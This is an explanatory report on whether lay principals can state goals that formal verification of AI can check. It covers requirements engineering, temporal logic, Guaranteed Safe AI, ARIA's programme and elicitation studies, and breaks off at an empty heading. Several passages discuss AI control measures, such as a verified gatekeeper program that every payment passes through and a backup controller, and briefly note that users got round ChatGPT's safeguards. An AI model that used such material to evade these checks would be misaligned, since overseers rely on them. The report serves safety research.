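# Can non-experts specify goals that formal verification of AI can check?

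## What formal verification checks, and where the principal comes in

Formal verification uses machine-checked proof to show that a system behaves as a precise description requires, in every case that a model of the system allows. Chip designers use it routinely to find faults in circuits before manufacture, and programmers use it on device drivers and other software in which a fault would be expensive. Researchers now want to extend it to AI, and some have proposed AI systems whose safety would rest on such proofs. An AI system that pays bills or books travel acts for a person or group, called its principal. Most principals have no training in logic, programming or requirements work. This report calls them non-expert, or lay, principals, even if they know the task itself well, as a doctor or an accountant may. The proof has to start from a description of the right behaviour, and the content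 of that description has to come from the principal.

### What a proof covers

A verifier is a program that takes a model of a system, a model of its environment (a "world model" in the AI safety literature) and a property the system should have. It searches for a run of the system in that environment that breaks the property. If it finds one, it returns that run to the user as a counterexample. If it establishes that none exists, it reports that the property holds, sometimes with a proof that other software can recheck. A specification is a collection of such properties written in a language with exact meaning. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) compares proof with two weaker checks. Testing covers finitely many inputs, and a runtime check catches a violation only when one occurs. A proof covers every possible input, but like the other two it can't begin without a specification.

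*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run as an infinite sequence of states, usually called a trace, and defines a property as a set of traces. A run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. A program has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. The definition is exact because each trace is either in the set or outside it. Whoever writes a property therefore sorts all possible runs into acceptable and unacceptable, including runs they never considered.

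That is why engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers, phrases the second question as "Did you test the right things?" Lahiri gives the example of someone who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. They may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every repeated number, which gives 1, 3, 4. A verifier can prove a program correct under either reading, but only the person who asked knows which one they meant. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. But users can misunderstand a property they wrote themselves, and *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) points out that they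 get no warning when this happens, because the tool applies the property as written.

### From a wish about the world to a specification for a machine

Much of the clearest thinking about this gap predates modern AI. Software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed it in the 1990s for requirements engineering, the branch of software work that establishes what a system is for. Zave dates the mature form of their scheme to a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering".

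A requirement, in the scheme, is a wish about the world, and its author need not mention the machine at all. A specification covers only what the machine does at its boundary with the world, through the signals it can receive and send. Domain assumptions join the two: they are statements about the world that hold whatever the machine does. With W for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the scheme is

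W, S ⊢ R

which reads: R follows from W and S together, with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, who writes E (for environment) where W stands here, borrows two terms from grammar. R is in the optative mood, the mood of wishes, and W in the indicative, the mood of facts.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. The controlling computer gets a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. But it gets no signal when someone enters, so the zoo's requirement is not yet a specification for the computer. Facts about the turnstile connect entries to pushes, which the computer can detect. Each entry follows a push, nobody can push again until the previous visitor is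 through, and a locked barrier will not move. Entries therefore can't exceed pushes, and a computer that keeps pushes from exceeding coins also keeps entries from exceeding coins. The computer has to lock the barrier in time, and hydraulic damping helps by guaranteeing at least 760 milliseconds between pushes. If the damper wore out, a quick visitor could follow a paying one in without paying, even though the program still met its specification.

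A requirement can fail even when no part has worn out. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of an automatic handbrake that must release when, and only when, the driver wants to set off. A car can't sense what the driver wants, so the designer assumes that drivers who want to set off press the accelerator, that pressing it raises the engine speed, that nothing else raises it, and that a sensor registers the rise. The specification is to set the brake control to "off" when the sensor reads "up". If the assumptions (W) are true, meeting the specification (S) ensures that the requirement (R) is met. But on a hot day the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up to drive it, and the brake releases although nobody wants to go anywhere. S still holds, but R fails because W included the false assumption that only the accelerator raises the engine speed. The designer could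 fix this by adding an exception for the air conditioning or a button for the driver to press.

Van Lamsweerde suggests that an Airbus A320 had the same kind of problem when landing in rain at Warsaw. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false when an aircraft slides on a film of water.

The principal decides R, which Jackson and Zave call the customer's prerogative. They also supply some of W, because they know things about their own affairs that no engineer could guess, and they supply the meaning of the words. Jackson observes that a term such as "payment" means different things to different speakers, and to one speaker at different times. The scheme therefore uses what Jackson calls a designation, an informal rule for recognising in the world whatever a formal term refers to. A proof cannot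 test a designation, because the things the term refers to are outside the logic.

### An invented example, and a logic for it

Later sections return to this invented example. A person whose AI assistant pays their bills tells it, "If the payee is new, check with me."

Under this instruction, the check should come before the money leaves. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, can express this order. It combines the ordinary connectives (and, or, not, if–then) with a few operators that range over the states of a trace. For a single new payee, *ask* means that the assistant asks the person for approval, *ok* that the person approves, and *pay* that money goes to this payee. Time runs from left to right in the traces below, a dash marks a state in which none of these happens, and the last state repeats forever.

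| Operator | Example formula | In plain words | A trace that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | always (not pay) | The assistant never pays this payee. | ask, – |
| eventually | eventually ask | The assistant asks at least once, now or later. | –, –, ask, – |
| next | next ok | The person approves in the second state. | ask, ok, – |
| until | (not pay) until ok | Approval comes, and no payment comes before it. | ask, –, ok, pay, – |
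| weak until | (not pay) weak until ok | No payment comes before approval, and approval may never come. | ask, – |

The first four operators follow the definitions in Greenman and colleagues; weak until is a common addition. A formula with no temporal operator concerns only the first state of the trace, so a rule meant to hold throughout needs an "always" in front of it. One reading of the person's instruction then comes out as

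always (new → ((not pay) weak until ok))

where *new* marks the arrival of a first bill from the payee and the arrow stands for "if … then".

The choice between the two kinds of "until" matters when the person ignores the assistant's message. An assistant that waits forever keeps the rule under weak until but breaks it under plain until, which requires approval to come eventually. The assistant cannot control whether approval comes, and Jackson and Zave exclude such cases on the principle that a specification may constrain only what the machine itself controls.

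### Safety and liveness

The same two operators illustrate the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which is used throughout the field. In the informal account that Alpern and Schneider start from, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" does happen. Under their exact definitions, every trace that violates a safety property has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy the property. For example, once the assistant has paid a new payee without approval, nothing it does later can undo the violation, which occurred at the time of that payment. With a liveness property, every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies the property. "Eventually ask" is a liveness property because the assistant may still ask however long it has stayed silent, so a finite log can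 never show a violation.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the proof uses Q, the smallest safety property that contains P, and L, the set of all traces except those in Q but outside P. The intersection of Q and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property because if some opening stretch had no continuation in L, all its continuations would lie in Q but outside P, and removing them from Q would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which is impossible. One of their examples is "until", which in the bill-paying case splits into the weak until formula (safety) and "eventually ok" (liveness).

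For a lay principal the practical point is how easily one half goes missing. A system that sits still and does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the programming newsletter Computer Things notes. An assistant that never asks and never pays keeps the formula above perfectly while the electricity company cuts off its owner. The person presumably took it for granted that the assistant would ask, and in LTL somebody has to write that down:

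always (new → eventually ask)

A question sent ten years late would satisfy even this requirement, so the usual fix is to add a deadline. At the zoo, for example, the machine must unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds of the payment. With a deadline, any violation happens at a definite time, which makes the property a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. LTL describes only the order of states, while signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time limits.

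### The steps from wish to checked behaviour

Getting from the person's wish to a proof about the assistant takes six steps. The following sections cover them in order, and each step has its own kind of error.

1. Choose the part of the wish that a machine can check. The error here is a convenient stand-in. The person may be worried about fraud, while the checkable condition is that an account number is missing from a list.
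2. Ask the person what they want, with the exceptions and the background facts. The error is omission. Perhaps nobody brings up the landlord who has just changed banks, or the plumber whom the person paid by hand for years before the assistant arrived.
3. Word the answer as a requirement. The error is a sentence with more than one meaning. "Check with me" could mean "wait for my approval" or "let me know", and even "if" has several readings, as Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues found in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021).
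4. Translate the requirement into logic. The error is a formula whose meaning differs from that of the sentence. Without the opening "always", for instance, the rule covers only a bill that arrives in the very first state.
5. Review the formula with the person, who accepts or rejects it. The error is a wrong approval: a verdict of "valid" on something that is not valid.
6. Verify that a model of the assistant satisfies the specification. A sound proof can still rest on a false assumption about the world. Suppose the environment model identifies payees by name, and a fraudster sends a bill in the name of the water company. The assistant pays without asking, and in the model no new payee ever appeared.

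The sixth step cannot catch a mistake made in any of the first four, because the verifier takes the formula as given. In *Modeling Missing Requirements*, Wayne calls such mistakes specification errors, where the code matches the design perfectly but the design fails the requirements. He warns that they can be harder to find than faults in the code. In the review step, somebody compares the formula with the original wish, but a lay principal cannot read the formula without help.

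## Deciding which parts of a goal can be checked

The same person may give an assistant both the instruction about new payees, which is fairly easy to write in logic, and the instruction "Don't waste my money", which is much harder. Before anyone asks a follow-up question or writes a formula, somebody has to decide which wishes a verifier should handle. Researchers disagree about how much verification can cover. Some hope to write specifications for "harm" itself, while others, including people who sell formal verification, think that most systems have no coherent specification to write down.

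### Why proof is no longer the hard part

For decades this disagreement had little practical effect, because few organisations could afford to verify even a system with a simple specification. That changed in 2026. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) describes how, in October, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the libraries' compiled code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes another project, in which many Claude agents worked on the kernel of a small operating system and wrote 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq.

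*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that AI suits this work because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. A language model can propose any number of bad proofs without doing damage, since a small trusted program rejects each one, but no such program rejects a mistaken specification. In the xv6 project, the agents also wrote specifications for individual functions. People need not fully trust those, because if two of them conflict, the proof of the top-level theorem fails and the agents have to fix them. The top-level theorem is not itself used in a higher-level proof that could expose a mistake in this way, so a person has to read it and judge whether it is the right one.

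*Pre-QED* (2026) shows how much can be missed at that point. The proofs about the 123 libraries took their specifications from fuzz harnesses, short programs that engineers write to test a library with random data. A harness typically calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so the resulting theorem covers only that order, but a user who sees the label "verified" may assume that the theorem covers the whole library. *Pre-QED* calls this gap "the dominant risk" now that proofs are easy to produce.

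To measure how much a good specification helps, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, built a checked formal specification for each of 500 real software issues described in ordinary language. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues unaided and 95.1% when it received the correct specification. When it had to write its own specification and verify against that, it did no better than unaided. Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the self-written specifications survived their audit. Their breakdown suggests a lower figure, since the audit rejected 51% of the specifications behind successful fixes and 92% of those behind failed ones. The usual fault was a specification that constrained only part of the required behaviour. Newer models may do better, but the experiment separates meeting a specification from writing one, and the model was weaker at writing one, a skill that proof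 can't supply. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, likewise reports that practitioners used to ask how to prove something about a system and now ask what they can prove about it.

### The case for specifying safety itself

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can find failures but can't rule them out. Its seventeen authors, who include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, note that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation. They want theory to make AI safer, as it did bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures eventually brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

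Their design has three components: an environment model, a verifier and a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. "Safety" here covers any especially important requirement, which is broader than Alpern and Schneider's sense. If a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier may instead bound the probability that the system fails. The environment model allows more wishes to become properties. Without one, a specification can mention only the system's inputs and outputs, as in "never send a payment above £500". "Never leave me unable to pay the rent" is about consequences, so it needs a model of the person's income and other spending.

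Dalrymple and colleagues list eight ways to obtain a specification, ranked by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to the invented bill-payer.

| Level | Source of the specification | For the bill-paying assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The assistant just pays. |
| 1 | Human judges follow their intuitions | A panel looks through its payments and objects to some. |
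| 2 | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | A second AI model reads "check with me" and rules on each payment. |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties | An engineer writes the "weak until" formula for new payees. |
| 4 | Logic on top, with neural networks that stand for human concepts | "Never pay a bill that the fraud detector flags." |
| 5 | AI writes the parts and humans audit all of them | AI drafts forty payment rules and someone reviews each one. |
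| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Experts define financial harm in full. |
| 7 | A complete encoding of what humans want in every context | The rules cover everything the person cares about. |

Someone who types an instruction to an AI assistant today is at level 2 at best. Level 3 is routine in some trades. For example, engineers who design automatic controllers write specifications that require a robot to avoid collisions or a drone to stay inside a safe region. Level 5 looks the most promising for a lay principal because AI does the writing, but it depends on an audit that the principal may not be able to carry out.

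The proposal's supporters openly acknowledge that the higher levels are difficult. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. The designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable proxy for harm is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The proxy may track harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. Learning the specification from data on human preferences doesn't solve the problem either, because even unlimited data usually fit more than one set of preferences.

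Dalrymple and colleagues offer several ways round this problem. Engineers can write a conservative specification, which forbids more than necessary so that whatever it allows is safe. They can also specify how the whole system should behave without specifying its parts. For example, nobody can define "correctly recognises a pedestrian" in logic, but a rule about how the whole car behaves is easier to write. AI systems can also suggest specifications, criticise them, or find cases in which two candidates differ.

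### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. It originally planned to pay a dedicated team to develop AI that could do the modelling and proving, but dropped that plan in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

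Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA also came to think that countries were less likely to agree early on its other original aim, that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid and similar infrastructure. ARIA's stated reasons for choosing cybersecurity are urgency and the promise of the field. Useful specifications are also comparatively easy to get in cybersecurity, so a success there would be weak evidence that wishes like the bill-payer's can be specified.

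The thesis still includes an ambitious kind of specification, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. One way to write it is

P(harm if the system acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε

where ε is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. The comparison suits the bill-payer, for whom an idle assistant is not a safe one. Under this rule the assistant answers only for the risk that it adds. But someone still has to define "harm" and choose ε, and the environment model has to predict what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing.

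Ammann expects that as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to understand and audit carefully. ARIA therefore funds research on how to draw out what people want and combine the wishes of several people.

### Two kinds of doubt

Some sceptics think the world is too hard to model. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that no engineered system comes with a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, roughly 80% of the risk of failure in a Mars mission comes from sources other than software.

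Biology is even harder. Dickson considers a proposal for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce anything harmful, and argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a human body would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, agrees about DNA and objects to the three-part design in general. He argues that it moves the problem, because its supporters now have to convince everyone that the environment model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal methods, but would rather researchers list the threats that worry them and examine each one directly.

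Ammann replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A specification could forbid any sequence that codes for a protein able to carry a virus into a human cell. Whether a sequence does this is a much smaller question than how ill a virus will make someone. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that drawback. It would still miss some dangers, such as DNA that someone inserts directly into a cell, which Dickson also mentions, because no virus has to carry that DNA in. The reply replaces "harmless" with a narrower property, and whether that is good enough depends on what the narrower property leaves out.

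Ammann also says the approach suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but concedes that it is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on how individual people behave. Many of a non-expert's goals for a personal assistant depend on such behavior.

The other doubt is whether the goal itself can be stated precisely. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, compares a large compiler with a web browser. He says verifying the compiler would be extremely expensive, but everyone knows roughly what it would mean, while nobody could say what to verify in a browser. Dodds thinks most software is like the browser, and that no precise and coherent specification of it can exist.

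Galois learned this from the PDF document format, even though PDF has a published standard, an association that maintains it and a vast stock of examples. The makers of the many PDF readers know that users blame the reader when a file won't open, so each reader repairs faulty files in a slightly different way. In one large collection, Galois could classify some files as clearly good and some as clearly bad, but it couldn't classify most of them. After several years' work with the PDF Association, Galois had a formal specification that neither described what real readers do nor settled what they should do.

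Clients were also uncertain. When asked whether a system should allow some behaviour, they would answer that they had never thought about that situation. A non-expert has neither the engineers nor the requirements documents that these clients had. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, Wayne gives the example of a program that should tell pictures of parks from pictures of birds, a goal that is simple to state but hard to formalise. A person can illustrate the goal with examples, but the examples don't define it. Wayne observes that verification has done well where people have an obvious way to express what they want, as with a compiler that must never mistranslate a program.

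Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to turn this doubt into a theorem. Let O be the true answer to whether something is harmful and I the specification's verdict. H(O) measures the uncertainty about O, and I(O; I) the part of it that the specification removes. Young claims that for an ambiguous concept

I(O; I) < H(O)

so that no finite specification captures harm completely. But the difference between the two sides is, by definition, the uncertainty about O that remains once the verdict is known. The inequality is strict exactly when some uncertainty remains, and that is the point in dispute. The formula restates the sceptic's premise and doesn't prove it. Even if the premise is true, a conservative specification can still be useful, because it only has to be right about the cases it allows.

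Better science and better sensors could at least partly answer Dickson's doubt, but they would not help Galois's clients, who had no settled view to model. Dickson also predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proof than with modelling and specification, and the results in *SWE-Proof* fit that prediction so far.

### Designing a system so that it can be checked

Supporters of verification answer both doubts by arguing that engineers can build new systems with verification in mind instead of verifying existing ones. A programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, is a good precedent. It produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter.

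For the bill-payer, the natural design is a small program between the assistant and the bank. Every payment has to pass through it, and it blocks any that break the rules. The assistant may be a neural network with billions of parameters, which Hatfield-Dodds rightly calls intractable to verify, but the proof needs to cover only the small program. Ammann describes a related arrangement in which a simple backup controller takes over whenever the main controller is about to leave the states from which the backup could still recover. Payments are hard to reverse once sent, but if the small program holds each one for a day, a mistake can still be corrected during that day.

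Mike Dodds doubts that a specification-first approach would be worth the effort for most systems. Making proofs easier to produce weakens that objection somewhat, but the larger complaint in the Galois article is about the work of deciding what to specify. The effort may well be worthwhile for a program that protects someone's bank account with a handful of rules that thousands of customers could share.

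But redesigning a system can't make a person's wishes precise, even if engineering gets cheaper. It can only give the system a clear boundary, force every action through one gate and make the relevant facts visible. If a designer finds "waste" too vague and builds a system that perfectly enforces a spending cap instead, that system enforces a different goal from the one the person had.

### A sorting test, with five wishes

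Mike Dodds of Galois lists five features of a useful formal specification, as a rule of thumb for whole systems. They can also serve as questions to ask about a single goal.

- **Clean:** can someone write the wish using a few simple notions, such as amounts, dates and lists?
- **Easy to reason about:** given a particular bill, can the person work out what the rule requires?
- **Encapsulated:** does the wish concern only what crosses the assistant's boundary, such as bills coming in and payments going out?
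- **Agreed:** would the person, and anyone else with a stake in the account, agree about which cases the wish covers?
- **Stable:** will the same rule still be right when payees, prices and habits change?

Here is how five wishes fare. The verdicts are judgements, and a reader may want to move one or two of them.

| Wish | Clean | Easy to reason about | Encapsulated | Agreed | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
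| "Never let the balance fall below £200." | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| "If the payee is new, check with me." | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| "Pay my bills on time." | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| "Never pay a scammer." | no | no | no | yes | no |
| "Don't waste my money." | no | no | no | no | no |

Even the £200 rule needs trimming. The obvious formula is always (balance ≥ 200), but the assistant doesn't control the balance. Suppose the account holds £260 and the assistant pays a £50 bill, which leaves £210. The person then buys a £30 pair of shoes and the balance drops to £180. By Jackson and Zave's principle the rule has to leave the person's own spending out, so the checkable version is

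always (pay → balance − amount ≥ 200)

which means that the assistant never makes a payment that would itself take the balance under £200. A verifier can handle this easily. It is also less than the person asked for, and somebody should tell them so.

The new-payee rule already applies at the assistant's boundary, but the word "new" is ambiguous. A payee could be new by name or by account number, and a couple with a joint account might disagree about whether a payee is new if only one of them has paid that payee before. The person can say which meaning they intend in a sentence once somebody asks.

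"Pay my bills on time" becomes a rule that the assistant sends the payment for each bill at least two working days before it is due. The bank's delays lie outside the boundary, so the rule can guarantee only that the payment is sent on time. Some bills are wrong, and the person doesn't want those paid. The rule can also conflict with the £200 rule. If the account holds £700 and rent of £650 is due, the assistant has to break one of the rules, and only the person can choose which.

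The scam wish fails as Dickson would predict. Once the facts are out, people largely agree on whether a payment went to a fraudster, so the concept is clear enough. But the assistant can't see the facts that matter, and fraudsters adapt to whatever it checks. A level 4 specification could forbid any payment that a fraud detector flags, but the proof would then be about the detector's output, not about fraud. A more useful, conservative rule is to pay only accounts that the person has approved. This stops most fraud by strangers, but it interrupts the person more often and doesn't prevent payment to an approved builder who bills for work he never did.

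"Don't waste my money" fails as a checkable goal for the reason Mike Dodds gives. The person may not know whether the gym membership is a waste, and may think differently in January and in June. Any precise rule used instead will be wrong in some cases. For example, a rule that cancels whatever the person hasn't used for three months would cancel the home insurance. It is better to leave this wish out of the proof, let the assistant raise doubtful cases with the person, and limit the damage from bad judgement. Young similarly proposes physical limits on a robot's speed and force that hold whatever the software does. The bill-paying assistant could be limited to a separate account that holds only this month's bill money and has no overdraft. It could still waste all of that money, but it could not touch the savings.

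Non-experts need help deciding which parts of a goal can be checked. Only they can judge whether a rule covers the right cases, but someone who knows what the logic can express must judge whether a wish can be reduced to amounts, dates and lists. An engineer or, increasingly, an AI model may do this. Either may replace a wish that is hard to formalize with an easier one that sounds similar, and the non-expert won't know to object unless they are told.

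## Asking people what they want

Even if the person and an engineer agree that a verifier can handle the new-payee rule, somebody still has to find out what the rule should do about a landlord who changes banks, a £4 parking charge or a bill that arrives while the person is on a plane. Software engineers call this step elicitation and have studied for decades how it goes wrong. Most of their evidence comes from interviews between a customer and an analyst whose job is to ask questions. Someone who types an instruction to an AI assistant usually has no analyst, and will probably leave out at least as much as those customers do.

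### What people leave out

The customer knows some of what is missing. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, call this tacit knowledge, meaning anything a customer knows but does not pass on, for whatever reason. One of their customers, an art historian, wanted software to help match paintings to artists. Many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, in specialised photo libraries, but he didn't think this worth mentioning. It came out when the analyst asked whether the files were JPEGs or TIFFs. The bill-payer may likewise not think the plumber worth mentioning.

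Sometimes neither the customer nor the analyst has the necessary knowledge. Another customer and the analyst discussed a smart lift, including its safety, but neither thought of certification. A mechanical engineer wanted software to help him follow a purchasing regulation, but he didn't know what the regulation required. The analyst needed the text of the regulation, or someone who knew it, because asking the engineer more questions would not have helped.

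Customers often leave out exceptions because they have never decided about them. Some of Galois's clients, for example, had not thought about the situation in question. Such clients may then learn that allowing one behaviour means permitting another, and have no view on that either. They make up their minds when asked, so the wording of the question and the cases it mentions can change their answer.

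People also leave out others when they say what they want. The person paying the bills may share the account with a partner, or have a sister who would take over if they fell ill, but neither the partner nor the sister typed the instruction.

### How often companies report the problem

*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports the second round of NaPiRE, a series of surveys of software companies that began in 2012. In this round, 228 companies in ten countries completed the questionnaire. Each respondent picked the five most serious problems from a list of 21. "Incomplete and/or hidden requirements" came first, chosen by 109 respondents (48%), and communication flaws between the project team and the customer came second, chosen by 93 (41%). Of the 109, 43 also named incomplete requirements as a major cause of project failure. Incomplete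 requirements were among the top three problems for companies of every size, whether they planned everything in advance or worked in short cycles.

The 48% is the share of companies that put the problem among their five worst, not a failure rate. One invited person answered for each company or business unit, and nobody checked the projects themselves. The answers about causes are still informative, because the respondents could easily have blamed their customers. Only 20 wrote that the customer doesn't know what he wants, while 41 blamed inexperienced requirements staff and 42 blamed lack of time.

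A survey can also count only the omissions that somebody eventually noticed. This may explain why *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), which draws on interviews at 12 companies, identified tacit knowledge as a difficulty when none of the earlier studies it used for comparison, including NaPiRE, had done so.

### How a misunderstanding gets through

Ferrari and his co-authors tried to observe the omissions as they happened. Ferrari, the only analyst, held 34 interviews with 18 customers who brought ideas for new software. Eleven of the customers were experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and public administration, and seven were software engineers. He noted every remark that struck him as ambiguous, 232 in all.

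Their model of how a remark gets across has two conditions:

accessible = interpretable ∧ acceptable

A customer's words are interpretable if the analyst can give them some meaning, and that meaning is acceptable if it fits what the analyst already believes about the customer's goals, other requirements and field. If either condition fails, the analyst notices and asks. The danger is a wrong meaning that meets both conditions. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing said that it should be able to change, because novelty relaxed her daughter. The analyst took this to mean a change of speed. He learned that she meant a change of direction when she later described choosing "three in this direction, two in this direction".

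Ferrari and colleagues consider an ambiguity useful when somebody notices it, because the question it prompts often brings out something the customer would not have volunteered. With experts from other fields, the most common problem was vocabulary the analyst didn't know (30% of the ambiguous remarks), and 61% of the hidden knowledge that surfaced was about the field. With software engineers, 59% of it was about what the software should do. Goals made up only 8% of the hidden knowledge that surfaced with the experts from other fields and 4% with the software engineers. The researchers warn that they did the classification themselves and that the counts are not a rigorous study. The counts also can't include misunderstandings that nobody discovered.

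A second listener catches some of the ambiguities that an analyst misses. In *Interview Review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2017), reviewers who went over interviews afterwards found such ambiguities in 46% of the cases. That result was preliminary, but a 2018 follow-up by Ferrari and Gnesi again found a considerable number. The bill-payer's conversation with an assistant leaves a transcript, so a friend or a second AI model could review it with almost no extra work.

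### Interviewers' mistakes

Interviewers cause part of the trouble. For *Common Mistakes of Student Analysts in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2017), experts listened to 18 interviews involving 36 students and listed nine main communication mistakes. *Teaching Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2019) studied a larger group, more than 240 master's students according to *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026). The students struggled most with phrasing, choosing and ordering questions, and they did not improve over three interviews each.

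Practice alone may therefore do little. That would fit *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006), a review of experiments that found, surprisingly, that the analyst's experience did not appear to matter. The NaPiRE respondents thought it did. Both could be right if experience helps only those who find out what they did wrong. In *SaPeer and ReverseSaPeer* (Ferrari, 2020), students role-played interviews, then looked for known mistakes in their own and one another's, and made significantly fewer mistakes afterwards. The experiment did not assign students to groups at random, so it is modest evidence, but it suggests giving whoever questions the bill-payer, human or machine, a list of the usual mistakes.

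### Which techniques draw out the most

The same review, *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011), compared ways of asking. Its search found 564 publications, of which 26 were usable, and these contained 30 studies. Together the studies tested 43 techniques and measured 50 different outcomes, so hardly any two studies matched. The reviewers therefore could not do a proper meta-analysis, which pools the numbers from repeats of one experiment. Instead, they grouped studies that compared similar techniques and looked at how many had results in the same direction.

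In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos added 13 studies to an earlier review and had to decide which techniques were the same under different names. For example, they counted what marketing researchers call "free elicitation" as an interview. Some findings rest on only a few studies. Two studies found that laddering gives fuller information than card sorting, and one found no difference.

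| Technique | What the person does | Result in the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers prepared questions | The most effective |
| Unstructured interview | Talks freely while the analyst follows up | Behind structured interviews, and easier to apply than laddering |
| Laddering | Builds a hierarchy of the things they deal with, prompted by the analyst | Almost as good as interviews |
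| Card sorting | Sorts cards into groups | Less effective, and less complete than laddering |
| Thinking aloud | Describes what they are doing while doing it | Less effective |
| Scenarios, prototypes, examples | Reacts to a story, a mock-up or a case | No finding |

The case for structured interviews is reasonable but not strong. Davis and colleagues call their findings preliminary because most of the studies had never been repeated. Many of the studies are from the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers wanted to extract specialists' knowledge for computer programs called expert systems. The researchers typically measured how much information they got and how long it took, which doesn't show whether a system built on that information suited anyone.

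In nearly all the experiments, the people answering had a lot of experience of the subject. In the clearest exception, they had little, and the techniques tended to perform equally well. Dieste and colleagues treat this as an oddity of one experiment. If it is more than that, the choice of technique may matter less for a lay principal who has never thought much about payments. But someone who pays bills arguably has experience, at least of their own bills.

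The gap in the last row of the table matters because most people would naturally try scenarios and examples with a non-expert. The nearest result is discouraging. Davis and colleagues found no significant benefit from intermediate representations, which show the customer a model of what they have said so far. A mock-up is a similar aid, though a customer can try it out.

An anecdote supports asking people for examples. A physician told Ferrari that the proposed system should cut unnecessary referrals to skin specialists. When asked for the most common cases, he described family doctors who prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic, which is a different problem. The analyst pointed this out, and the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then changed the main goal to helping family doctors recognise a condition that could be severe. He and the analyst had already agreed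 on the first goal, and the conflict emerged only when he described actual cases.

### When a language model asks the questions

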